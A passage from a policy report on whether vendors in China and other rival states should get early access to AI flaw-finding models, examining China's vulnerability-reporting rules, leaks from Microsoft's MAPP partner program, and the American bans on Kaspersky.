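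Cary and Del Rosso (2023) report in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the regulations also cover foreign companies that do business in China. They spoke to one foreign company that was complying, and Cary says its local branch made that decision. Cary doubts that regulators could force Microsoft or Apple to do the same, and would be astonished if Microsoft took part without some workaround. Microsoft, Apple and Cisco all sell in China and were among Glasswing's launch partners. On paper, the 48-hour rule therefore covers findings by companies that nobody proposes to exclude from early access. The main difference is that Beijing can enforce the rule more easily on Hikvision.

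### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The rule appears to be unchanged. Chambers treats it as current law, and Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules lists it as in force, under the entry *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (Xu, 2025) reports that China amended the Cybersecurity Law with effect from January 1, 2026. The regulations depend on that law for their penalties, so the fines may have changed since 2021.

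The industry ministry is also drawing in the private platforms where researchers submit flaws. Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reported that the ministry's flaw database and the first 18 of these platforms signed a "self-discipline" pact on November 10, 2026. The pact covers how platforms register with the state, manage their users, and handle flaws from collection to publication. The platforms helped write it, but the database organized the work, so the pact is probably less voluntary than its name suggests.

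Enforcement is harder to follow than the law itself. The best-known case is still one from the regulations' first months.

### Log4j and the suspension of Alibaba Cloud

Log4j is a free component that programs use to keep a record of what they do, and a huge number of products contain it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw that could let an attacker take over a machine running it. Alibaba followed the norms of coordinated disclosure and reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The flaw became public about two weeks later, in December. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

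The legal ground for the suspension is disputed. Apache, not Alibaba, provides Log4j, and the regulations only encourage outsiders to tell the ministry about flaws in someone else's product. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that researchers "seem" to have a duty to report those flaws too. Alternatively, Alibaba's own products may have contained Log4j, which would have required it to report the flaw. Or the partnership may have carried its own obligations. The penalty fits that explanation best, since the ministry suspended the partnership and announced no fine.

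Whichever of these explanations is right, Chinese companies could conclude that they should tell the ministry about flaws even when the law may not require it. An engineer in Hangzhou who helps maintain an open-source project now has a reason to report its flaws to the state, whether or not the project counts as a "provider". If Alibaba had told the ministry within 48 hours, officials would have known about one of the most dangerous flaws in years almost two weeks before the public did. Excluding Alibaba from American AI programs would have made no difference, because its engineer found the flaw without them.

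### The path from a vendor's report to an intelligence office

If a camera maker reports a flaw to the industry ministry, regulations require the ministry to share the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national CERT. CNCERT runs its own flaw database, CNVD, and distributes data from it to partner organizations, which are supposed to use the data in the security services they sell.

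Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Two others are Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies how to carry out and defend against long-running intrusions. Cary compares the arrangement to a hypothetical American law requiring companies to report flaws to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, with the CIA and the National Security Agency as partners in CISA's database.

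| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The camera maker reports the flaw to the industry ministry | The regulations |
| The ministry passes it to CNCERT and the police ministry | The regulations |
| CNCERT's database passes it to partners, including an intelligence office | The database's charter and partner list; the amount of detail and the speed are unknown |
| A partner gives it to government hackers | Inference from the partners' ties and past conduct |
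| The hackers use it before the patch | Inference from the number and timing of attacks |

The speed of the third step matters because a flaw loses much of its value once customers have the patch. If the ministry passes on a report the same day, the intelligence office gets a zero-day, but if the ministry takes a month and the vendor repairs the flaw in two weeks, the office gets little that it couldn't learn from the public update. Cary and Del Rosso could not determine which is closer to the truth. The ministry's platform admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

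Cary and Del Rosso support the fourth step by arguing that organizations with hacking missions would be negligent if they didn't use reports available to them. That is quite persuasive as a prediction about an intelligence service, but it shows only that the service has the opportunity and motive to use the reports, not that it does. The sharing also has a legitimate purpose. A security company that knows about a flaw early can block attacks on its customers before a patch exists, and Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that this could give Chinese defenders an advantage over American ones.

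Even without CNCERT, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would have other ways to learn of the flaws. The industry ministry's system has five specialized databases, and the two researchers found membership lists for four of them. Of the 103 companies on those lists, 48 also report flaws to a separate database that the MSS runs.

### The intelligence ministry's own database

This database, known as CNNVD, doesn't depend on the 48-hour rule, because security companies that join it as "technical support units" agree to submit a certain number of flaws each year. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also warn the ministry about critical flaws that it sees attackers using. The two lower tiers have lighter requirements.

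The program grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the requirements for each tier that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the ministry at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They think the ministry almost certainly evaluates the flaws for use in attacks.

These figures are totals of minimum requirements, though people often quote them as counts of actual flaws. The true number could be much higher if companies exceed the minimum, or lower if some fall short or submit the same flaw. Outsiders can't check, because CNNVD's public entries cite only public sources and don't name the companies. The figures also predate AI models that search for flaws. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 said its model had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which the government had confirmed, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese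 cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”, and Yitianzhen* (2026). If most of the others are real, the model found more flaws than all 151 companies together must submit in a year.

Giving a router maker early access would therefore add to the flaws that China's intelligence service already knows about. The additions would still matter for the maker's own products, because outside researchers rarely see the source code of those products.

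### Do the reported flaws turn into attacks?

The earliest evidence comes from Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence on cyber threats. In 2017 it compared how quickly CNNVD and its American counterpart published the same flaws. It examined 300 that had unusually long delays in China or a link to malware used by Chinese state hackers. The company's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* reports that a Chinese group exploited one of them, a Microsoft Office flaw, before CNNVD published it. The paper concludes that the ministry probably held back serious flaws to see whether its hackers could use them.

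After the study appeared, CNNVD changed the publication dates of at least 267 flaws to make them look older, according to iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them*. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* treats the change as an implicit confirmation. The change is hard to explain as routine maintenance, though an agency might also hide long delays out of embarrassment.

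This is good evidence that the ministry used a public safety database for intelligence work, but it is weaker evidence about vendor reports. The researchers chose suspicious cases, so the sample can't show how common the practice was. The Office flaw was also public in the United States by then, and Microsoft had patched it. The delay kept Chinese computer users uninformed about a known danger, which helped anyone spying on them, but it didn't give the ministry secret knowledge of the flaw. These events also took place four years before the 48-hour rule.

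A more direct case comes from a hacking contest. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from traveling to foreign competitions, where they had won large prizes by breaking into common products, and later set up its own, the Tianfu Cup. Cary cites a 2021 report in *MIT Technology Review* that the government obtained a flaw from the Tianfu Cup within a day and used it against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A Chinese researcher had revealed the flaw at the contest, so the government did not need a vendor to report it.

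The most cited evidence on the 48-hour rule itself is a 2022 Microsoft report, which found that hacking groups in China were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the regulations. Cary and Del Rosso note that the report covered less than a year of data under the rule. Microsoft sees attacks on a very large number of computers, so the increase was probably real, but seeing the attacks doesn't show where the hackers got the flaws.

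Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) reports that China's observed use of zero-days has declined since 2023, while its ability to find and manage flaws has grown. The company reads this as a sign that China is stockpiling flaws for a future conflict. That is possible, but the decline could also mean that Chinese hackers have become harder to detect, or that they need fewer zero-days because so many devices still lack patches for old flaws. If analysts treat both a rise and a fall in attacks as evidence that the rule supplies hackers with flaws, they can't use the number of attacks to test that claim.

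For router makers, the targets that attackers choose are more informative. Dark Reading's *Zero-Days in Edge Devices Become China's Cyber Warfare Tactic of Choice* reports a 2023 Recorded Future estimate that 85 percent of the known zero-days used by Chinese state groups since 2021 were in internet-facing systems, such as firewalls and remote-access servers. A home router also sits between the internet and the devices behind it, so a leaked flaw in one would probably interest these groups more than a flaw in accounting software.

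There is also evidence that the state doesn't pass some flaws on to vendors. CNCERT's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. One explanation is that CNCERT now waits for a patch before publishing, but Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the industry ministry isn't telling the manufacturers about the flaws, so no patches are coming. One foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry and received no reports from other researchers in return, while reports from China fell sharply. A single company's experience can't establish that this is policy. If the suspicion is right, though, customers abroad are at greater risk from flaws that researchers give the state than from those that vendors report, because a vendor that reports a flaw already knows it needs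 fixing.

Chinese agencies sometimes know about flaws first. Edwards found in *Red Vulns Rising* that the Chinese databases CNVD and CNNVD mostly repeat what the CVE system publishes, but that about 1,400 flaws appeared in them before becoming public elsewhere, often by several months. However, an agency that wanted to keep those flaws for its hackers would probably not have put them in a public database.

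### What timing can prove

Timing alone doesn't prove that Chinese hackers learned of a flaw from the ministry. If a vendor reports a flaw to the ministry on March 1, Chinese hackers exploit it on March 20, and the patch comes out on April 10, the hackers may have learned of it from the ministry. But they might also have found it themselves in January and attacked quietly for weeks before anyone noticed, or they might have bought it or stolen it from the vendor. The suspected leak of SharePoint flaws in 2025, for example, involved Microsoft's partner program rather than the ministry's database.

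Timing can rule out a leak more easily than it can prove one. If the first attack came before the vendor knew about the flaw, the vendor's report can't have caused it. To show that reports do cause attacks, a researcher would need a comparison group and the dates vendors filed their reports, which the ministry doesn't publish. The researcher could compare flaws in similar products from vendors that report to the ministry and vendors that don't. If hackers linked to China attacked the reported flaws more often than the unreported ones between discovery and patch, and criminals didn't, the ministry would be a plausible source of the leak.

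A host that gave vendors proof-of-concept code could also mark each copy with a different harmless detail, such as an unusual sequence of meaningless bytes. If one of these marks turned up in an attack, the host would know which copy had leaked, but not whether it had leaked through the ministry or an employee. A careful attacker would rewrite the code, so the lack of a mark would be only weak evidence that nothing had leaked.

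None of the studies above traces a flaw from a Chinese vendor's report about its own product to an attack on that product's users. The earlier example with invented numbers assumed that the state exploits every flaw it learns about. The regulations justify the example's 90 percent chance that the state learns of a flaw, but nothing supports the assumption that it exploits them all. If it exploited only about one in 20, as attackers have in the past, sending reports would lead to almost 29,000 fewer break-ins than exclusion, rather than 5,700 fewer. The share may well be higher than one in 20, because the state would choose the most useful flaws and AI makes them easier to exploit.

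### American, European and Russian rules

The United States has no general law that makes vendors report new flaws to the government. Cary and Del Rosso point out that nobody can even compel a company to submit one to the CVE system. The government still learns of many flaws because its agencies find and buy them. Intelligence agencies and civilian departments use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together which flaws to disclose. The published policy favors disclosure, but most of the decisions are secret. The dangers of keeping flaws secret became clear in 2017, when somebody published a Windows attack tool that the National Security Agency had withheld, and the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world.

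For early access, it matters whether a spy receives a flaw from a vendor or buys it from a broker, even if the person whose router is hacked won't care. If Hikvision uses Mythos to find 50 flaws in its products, Chinese law requires it to report them to a ministry whose partners include an agency that might want to use them. If Cisco found 50 flaws the same way, American law wouldn't automatically require it to give them to such an agency.

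The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws only if attackers are already exploiting them, as Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) explain in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*. The duty began in September 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Both go through a single platform to a national incident-response team and ENISA. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*.

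The European deadline is shorter than China's, but the reports are less useful to a spy because someone is already using the flaw and may soon reveal it. The reports could still help a spy, since the attacker may be a single small group and officials receive the notice before every customer has a patch. Some European response teams also work closely with intelligence services.

Russia relies more on sector-specific rules. FSTEC, an agency under the defense ministry, runs the national flaw database and certifies security products for government use. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents to a system run by the FSB, the domestic security service. In 2025 Russian lawmakers were considering a bill that would also require researchers to report the flaws they find to security agencies, which would bring Russia closer to China's approach.

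| | Trigger | Recipient | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A vendor learns of any flaw in its product | Industry ministry, then the police ministry and CNCERT | Repairs and warnings; probably also hacking |
| United States | A federal agency finds or buys an unknown flaw | A group of government agencies | Disclosure to the vendor, or spying and law enforcement |
| European Union | A manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw | National response team and ENISA | Warnings and coordinated defense |
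| Russia | An incident at critical infrastructure; other duties for certified products | FSB for incidents, FSTEC for certified products | Defense; outsiders can't rule out hacking |

Katie Moussouris, who helped develop the practice of paying researchers for flaw reports, worried in 2021 that other governments would copy China's deadline. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, she warned that any government that collects unpatched flaws creates a store that its adversaries will try to steal. AI makes that store larger and more tempting. If Hikvision used Mythos to find 200 flaws and reported them all within two days, China's industry ministry would have to protect the list from American spies, Russian spies and criminals. Under the European rule, Hikvision would report a flaw only after learning that someone was exploiting it.

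## Have foreign security partners leaked? Microsoft's Chinese partners and Kaspersky

No public evidence links a Chinese vendor's mandatory report of a flaw to an attack on that vendor's customers. Two older arrangements come closer to showing whether companies under a rival government keep security secrets. For well over a decade, Microsoft told Chinese security companies about flaws in its products before it released the patches. Until 2024, antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Moscow-based company, ran with deep access on American computers. Neither case is the same as giving a camera maker an AI model, but both gave foreign companies something their governments' hackers would have wanted.

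### What Microsoft tells its partners, and when

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers start comparing the old and new code that day to find the flaws, so an antivirus company that learns of the flaws only then has no head start. Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give security companies that head start. According to Microsoft's rules for the program, members receive technical details of upcoming fixes and occasionally proof-of-concept code. They use this information to write detection rules that block attacks, so customers who haven't installed the patch yet have some protection.

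Until 2025 most members got this information 24 hours ahead. A second tier got it five days ahead, and a small group of vetted companies got it up to two weeks ahead. Every member signs a nondisclosure agreement and promises not to make or sell attack tools.

The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 members. Microsoft gets less than 2 percent of its revenue from China, but many people there run Windows with Chinese security products, and Microsoft can help protect them through the products' makers. Mei Danowski, who writes a newsletter on China's security industry, thinks it's reasonable to include old firms with large global businesses as long as they aren't under sanctions.

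Twelve of the 19 had promised Microsoft secrecy while also agreeing to supply flaws each year to CNNVD, the database run by China's intelligence ministry. They could have kept both promises by submitting only flaws they found themselves, but Microsoft had no way to check. One of the twelve, Legendsec, belongs to Qi An Xin, which held 13 percent of i-Soon, a hacking contractor whose internal files leaked in 2024. In the leaked chats, i-Soon's executives discussed whether they could get the details of a flaw from the police ministry. They weren't discussing a MAPP notice, but they evidently saw the ministry as a possible source.

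### One proved leak and one suspected one

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code that crashed unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who discovered the flaw, recognized data from his original report in the code. It also contained what looked like a Microsoft case number. Microsoft investigated and expelled a member, Hangzhou DPtech, for breaking its nondisclosure agreement.

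This is the clearest evidence in either case that a partner leaked, largely because the person who passed on the code carelessly left marks of its origin in it. The code surfaced after the patch, when attackers could already study the fix. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government was involved, and an employee showing off would explain the leak equally well.

The evidence from 2021 is weaker. Chinese hackers used several flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, to break into tens of thousands of organizations. TechCentral reported that Microsoft had told its top tier of members about a critical flaw around February 18, before releasing the patch on March 2, and that it was looking into at least two Chinese companies as possible sources of a leak. Microsoft didn't publicly name the companies. The first attacks had begun in January, so a leak of the February notice can't have started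 them, but it could explain why other groups joined in and the attacks multiplied in the last days before the patch.

### SharePoint in July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, broke into it at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $100,000. The contest's organizers passed the details to Microsoft, which began preparing a patch.

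| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 24 | Microsoft sends MAPP members a first notice |
| July 3 | Second notice |
| July 7 | Third notice; first known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| July 8 | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |
| July 18 | Large-scale attacks begin, some with ransomware |
| July 20 | Microsoft starts releasing emergency fixes |

Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* credits the notice dates to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the attacks to three groups. Two, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, work for the Chinese state. The third, Storm-2603, spread ransomware, and Microsoft has only moderate confidence that it is based in China. The attackers breached more than 400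 government agencies and companies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

Childs thinks the "likeliest scenario" is that somebody in MAPP used the notices to build the attack, and finds it reasonable to speculate that the company was Chinese. According to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, which quotes The Register, Childs also points out that the attack got past the patch Microsoft released the next day. That would be easy to explain if the attackers had known what the patch would change.

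The dates support this theory only for some members. June 24 was two weeks before the patch, when the first notice normally goes out, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. The other two dates match the five-day and 24-hour tiers. A member that heard on June 24 had almost two weeks to leak the details before the first attack, but one in the lowest tier would have heard on the day the attacks began. Public accounts don't specify which tier each Chinese company was in. If all 19 were in the lowest tier, a Chinese leak is much less likely.

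The attackers may also not have needed a leak. Kaspersky's *ToolShell*, a technical analysis of the attacks, found that the main exploit was almost identical to one for a SharePoint flaw from 2020, and that the July 8 patch was easy to get around. The patch was so narrow that a group that knew the older attack might have gotten past it by luck while trying variations. The researcher Soroush Dalili used Google's Gemini to help reproduce the attack, and Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable suggests that the hackers could have used AI in a similar way.

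Flaws could also leak through Microsoft's own staff. ProPublica discovered that Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, including the version that the hackers attacked. It found no evidence that the engineers had any role in the hack, and Microsoft said an American engineer supervised them. Still, if Chinese officials wanted early knowledge of SharePoint's flaws, those engineers were at least as good a source as an antivirus company.

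Microsoft investigated the partner program but published no finding that a member had leaked. In August 2025 its spokesman David Cuddy said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal (2025).

Even a proven leak before July 8 would explain only part of the damage. The Wire China describes a massive campaign on July 7, but Microsoft reports only attempts from that date. Eye Security first saw large-scale attacks on July 18, according to Krebs on Security (2025), which matches Kaspersky's data. By then the incomplete patch had been public for ten days, and anyone could have studied it. That patch probably exposed more organizations than any leak did.

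### Less detail, later

Microsoft changed the program in July 2025, while the attacks were still under way or just after. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, only "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch. The program's current rules now give these members general information six hours before the patch. They can't move up to the higher tiers, whose members still get details one to five days ahead or, by invitation, help test Microsoft's guidance.

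Microsoft didn't expel the Chinese members as a group. Its current published list still has at least ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu. Huawei left the program in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, but those expulsions followed US export controls on the two companies.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, argues in *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) that the change "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes MAPP notices to hackers. The institute also urges other technology companies to shut out Chinese partners. But Microsoft would have had reason to make the same change if it only thought a leak was possible, especially with Congress and the press asking about China. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thinks this attention probably pushed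 the company to act on suspicions it had held for years.

Under the new timing, members get notice only six hours before a patch is public. Even if China's 48-hour rule applied to these notices, a member could comply in full and report nothing until the patch was out. (Strictly, the rule covers only a company's own products, so Microsoft's criterion is broader than the law.) A member that wanted to help the government could still call an official at once, but hackers would have at most six hours to use the information before the patch came out, and no working code to start from.

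This change leaves Windows users in China with weaker protection. A security company can write a better blocking rule with a working attack and a day's notice than with a general description and six hours' notice. Dakota Cary, who studied China's reporting rules, called the change "fantastic" but acknowledged that Microsoft has to weigh the safety of Chinese users against the danger of an attack. Adam Kozy of the consultancy SinaCyber thinks keeping Chinese members also gives Americans a better view of what China can do.

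At the same time, Microsoft confirmed that it had closed the centers in China where officials could inspect its source code for hidden backdoors. Nobody had visited one since 2019. Kaspersky was offering Western governments the same kind of inspection, but it helped Kaspersky no more than it had helped Microsoft.

### Kaspersky's record as a defender

Kaspersky has exposed some of the most sophisticated spying campaigns known. In 2012 its researchers described Flame, a large spying program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. In 2015 they reported on the Equation Group, a highly skilled hacking group widely believed to belong to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The company has also published research on Turla and Sofacy, two groups that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. That research is hard to reconcile with the view that Kaspersky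 simply protects Moscow.

Kaspersky's best-known recent discovery is Operation Triangulation. In 2023 the company noticed odd traffic from iPhones on its office network and found that somebody had been spying on its employees. The attackers sent an invisible iMessage that used four zero-days in a row to take over the phone without the owner touching anything. Kaspersky reported the flaws to Apple, which fixed them for all iPhone users. Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the NSA and Apple of running the operation together. Apple denied working with any government to put a backdoor in its products, and Kaspersky didn't name a culprit.

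American security therefore gained from a Russian company's work, even when that work may have exposed an American operation. The US government could reasonably regard the same discoveries as harmful, because a company that is good at finding hidden spyware will also find the NSA's.

### The NSA files

In October 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian government hackers had stolen secret NSA files from a worker's home computer in 2015, apparently after locating the files through the computer's Kaspersky software. Days later The New York Times reported that Israeli spies had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian hackers use the company's software to search for the code names of American programs.

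It is technically easy for an antivirus company to collect secret files from its customers' computers. Its software reads every file on a computer to look for malware, and it can send suspicious files to the company for study. The company chooses what counts as suspicious by writing detection rules, and a rule that looks for the name of a virus could just as well look for the name of a secret program.

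Kaspersky replied with the results of an internal investigation. It said that in late 2014 its software had detected Equation Group malware on a computer in the United States and uploaded a compressed archive, as it would for any customer who had agreed to share samples. An analyst found source code and documents with classification markings in the archive and told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the files deleted. The company said nobody outside it received them. It also said the computer's owner had switched off the antivirus to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which infected the computer with a backdoor that other people could have used.

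Both sides agree that secret NSA files reached Kaspersky's servers, but they disagree about who else got them. The company may have helped Russian intelligence, Russian intelligence may have tapped its systems without permission, or a thief may have got in through the pirated software. Press reports about Israel's discovery favor the first two explanations, but they relied on unnamed officials and didn't settle which was right. The difference between those two matters a great deal for judging whether the company behaved badly, but hardly matters to a customer with secrets, because Russian intelligence would have got the files either way.

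Kaspersky responded to the distrust with its Global Transparency Initiative. In 2018 it opened its first transparency center in Zurich, where governments and business customers could examine its source code and updates. It also moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland. Visitors to these centers can confirm that the code they are shown contains no backdoor they recognize. But antivirus companies send out new detection rules many times a day, and an inspection cannot cover rules that engineers in Moscow write afterward.

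### Two American bans

The first ban came in September 2017, before the public knew about the NSA files, when the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to begin removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. It cited ties between company officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let intelligence agencies demand help. Congress then banned the products throughout the federal government. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2018 because it saw the ban as protection for government networks, not punishment.

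The second ban, in June 2024, covered everyone in the United States. It relied on a 2019 executive order that lets the Commerce Department block technology transactions involving a "foreign adversary" if they pose an undue or unacceptable risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three reasons for the ban. Kaspersky has to obey Russian law, including requests from the FSB, and the company didn't dispute this obligation. Its software can read almost anything on a customer's computer. Because Kaspersky controls the updates, the Russian government could use the company to install malware or to withhold protection from chosen victims.

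In the public document, the bureau doesn't allege any specific occasion on which Kaspersky did any of this. It also sets aside the company's defensive record, writing that better security for Kaspersky's customers doesn't necessarily improve national security and that the deciding question is whether Russia could use the software to harm the United States. On this reasoning, no number of discoveries like Triangulation could have changed the bureau's decision.

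Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and proposed technical safeguards. The bureau rejected these proposals because engineers in Russia could still have reached the systems, and the company's leaders could have rewritten any internal policy. Probably only cutting the American business off from Russia would have satisfied the bureau, but that business had little to sell without the Russian engineers.

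On the day it announced the ban, Commerce also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American exports. It did accuse these companies of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, but it published no evidence. The Treasury sanctioned twelve senior people at Kaspersky, according to Nixon Peabody's *Final determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (2024), but did not sanction Eugene Kaspersky or the company itself.

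The government didn't treat the danger as an emergency. The Justice Department asked for the review in August 2021, and Commerce took almost three years to finish it. American customers could then keep getting updates for another three months, until September 29, 2024.

### Customers and research after the ban

Kaspersky closed its American business and, in September 2024, moved its home customers to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango, so that they would still be protected when Kaspersky's updates stopped. It had announced the switch by email, but many customers were surprised to find an unfamiliar program in Kaspersky's place. The switch also showed the power that worried Commerce, because a company that can replace its own software on customers' computers overnight could also install something harmful.

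Americans can still use most of Kaspersky's research because the ban exempts purely informational products, such as security training and reports on new threats. In March 2025 the company discovered a zero-day in Google Chrome that spies were using against Russian newspapers, universities and government offices. It reported the flaw to Google, which fixed the browser for everyone. That summer Kaspersky explained why Microsoft's first SharePoint patch had failed, and warned that some customers who had installed it were still vulnerable because they had missed an extra step that Microsoft's guidance didn't mention.

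So far, the United States has stopped Kaspersky's software from running on American machines without losing access to what Kaspersky finds. Such a ban is easier for antivirus software than for router firmware, because an American using Kaspersky could switch to one of a dozen competitors in an afternoon, while a telecom company with half a million Chinese routers in customers' homes can't replace them that quickly.

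### Conduct or exposure?

| Case | What is established | What is only suspected | Basis for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPtech, 2012 | The company broke its agreement with Microsoft | Any government role | Conduct |
| Exchange, 2021 | Microsoft had sent members a notice before the patch | At least two Chinese members leaked | No public finding |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Groups linked to China attacked a day before the patch | A MAPP member leaked | Exposure to reporting laws |
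| Kaspersky and the NSA files | Kaspersky's software copied the files | The company or its systems gave Russia access | Exposure, mainly |
| Kaspersky, 2024 ban | The company must obey requests from Russian intelligence | It has cooperated with intelligence on hacking | Exposure |

In 2012, Microsoft punished one company for its conduct, but its 2025 rule and both American bans rest mainly on what a foreign government could demand. Governments have a fair argument for acting this way, because they may never get proof of a secret order, and waiting for it means letting the damage happen first. But companies then have little to gain from behaving well. After 2017, Kaspersky spent years opening its code to inspectors and reporting zero-days to American companies, and the US government treated it more harshly than before.

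The MAPP record also gives a rough idea of how often partners leak. Between 2008 and the summer of 2025, Microsoft sent out roughly 200 monthly rounds of notices, and the public record contains one proved leak and two suspected ones. Microsoft patches around a thousand flaws a year, and attackers from all countries are known to exploit only a few dozen of them before the patch. Even if Chinese partners had caused all of those attacks, which they certainly didn't, the share of flaws leaked and then used would be a few percent. That is far below the 100 percent assumed in the earlier worked example, where the state exploits every flaw it hears about.

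But a low rate in MAPP doesn't mean the rate would be low for early access. Most members knew of a flaw for only a day, which left hackers little time to build an attack by hand. A camera maker that finds a flaw with an AI model might need 90 days to repair it, and the hackers might have an AI model too. Quiet attacks on a few targets may also never appear in the statistics. The average matters less than the worst case, since a single leaked flaw in a product like Exchange can harm tens of thousands of organizations.

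### Would the same compromise work for an AI model?

Microsoft's change reduced the danger without cutting off every Chinese company. An AI company could likewise give vendors in rival states less detail and share it later, but whether that helps depends on what the vendors need the information for.

Microsoft's two restrictions, a vague description and a delay, work for MAPP members because they only have to recognize attacks. Microsoft repairs the flaw, and the delay ends when the patch comes out. A vendor such as Hikvision would have to repair flaws in its own code, so the same restrictions would mostly postpone the repair. A vague description would slow Hikvision's engineers down, and a delay would help nobody, because no patch for its cameras can exist until the company knows what to fix.

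Holding back proof-of-concept code also protects less than it did in 2012. Wijayadi and colleagues found that AI agents can already build some working attacks just by comparing the old and patched versions of software. A government with a good model may be able to write the code that Microsoft now withholds, and six hours may be enough time to do it. Stronger models will therefore weaken Microsoft's rule even for the program it was written for.

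Limiting the detail a vendor gets is even harder when it has direct access to a model. A MAPP member can't get more detail from a written notice than Microsoft put in it, but a user can ask a model follow-up questions. If the AI company blocks those questions and returns only short descriptions, the account becomes a scanning service, which is close to notify-only.

AI companies could adapt this delay. Suppose a company gives a new model to vendors in friendly countries in January, lets selected vendors in rival states use it in June, and plans a public release in July. Cisco and Microsoft would have five months to patch before a Chinese vendor could use the model to search their products, so the vendor would find fewer flaws. The camera owner in Brazil would get a month's head start over criminals instead of none. A month is too short for a vendor that takes a year to ship an update, and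 the Chinese state could still read the camera's flaws. But the arrangement would disadvantage friendly vendors very little. It makes sense only for models that the public will eventually get, which so far excludes the Mythos models.

Security companies in rival states fit the original scheme better. When an AI model finds a flaw in a shared component such as the Linux kernel, a router maker can do almost nothing with six hours' notice, because it needs weeks to build and test new firmware. A company like NSFOCUS, a Chinese MAPP member with customers abroad, could send out a rule the same evening to block the attack. That would protect offices and hospitals whose routers sit behind its products, but not a shopkeeper who has one camera and no firewall.

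AI companies could also ask applicants, as Microsoft does for MAPP, to disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Such a duty is more directly related to the risk of leaks than a company's ownership is. A Swedish router maker with its firmware team in Shenzhen would probably have to disclose one, while Chinese-owned KUKA might not, because its engineers work under German law. The question would need careful wording, because European manufacturers now have to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and that duty alone shouldn't put a company like Siemens in the lowest tier.

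Microsoft's test is whether a company must automatically report new flaws to its government. Kaspersky might have truthfully passed that test in 2024, because Russia had no general rule requiring companies to report every new flaw. Commerce banned the company because the FSB could demand its help at any time, and listed Kaspersky's knowledge of unpublished flaws in other companies' software among the dangers. An early-access program that used only Microsoft's test would not account for this power to demand information, and would admit Russian vendors much more easily than Chinese ones.

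## How exposed other countries are to flaws in rival-state products

The case for helping vendors in rival states depends on how many people in other countries use their products, and how many of those users would install a fix. Sales figures give a rough estimate of the number of users, but many of them would probably never install a fix.

### Counting routers, cameras and phone networks

Nobody keeps a register of devices in use, so analysts estimate from sales, internet scans or surveys of buyers.

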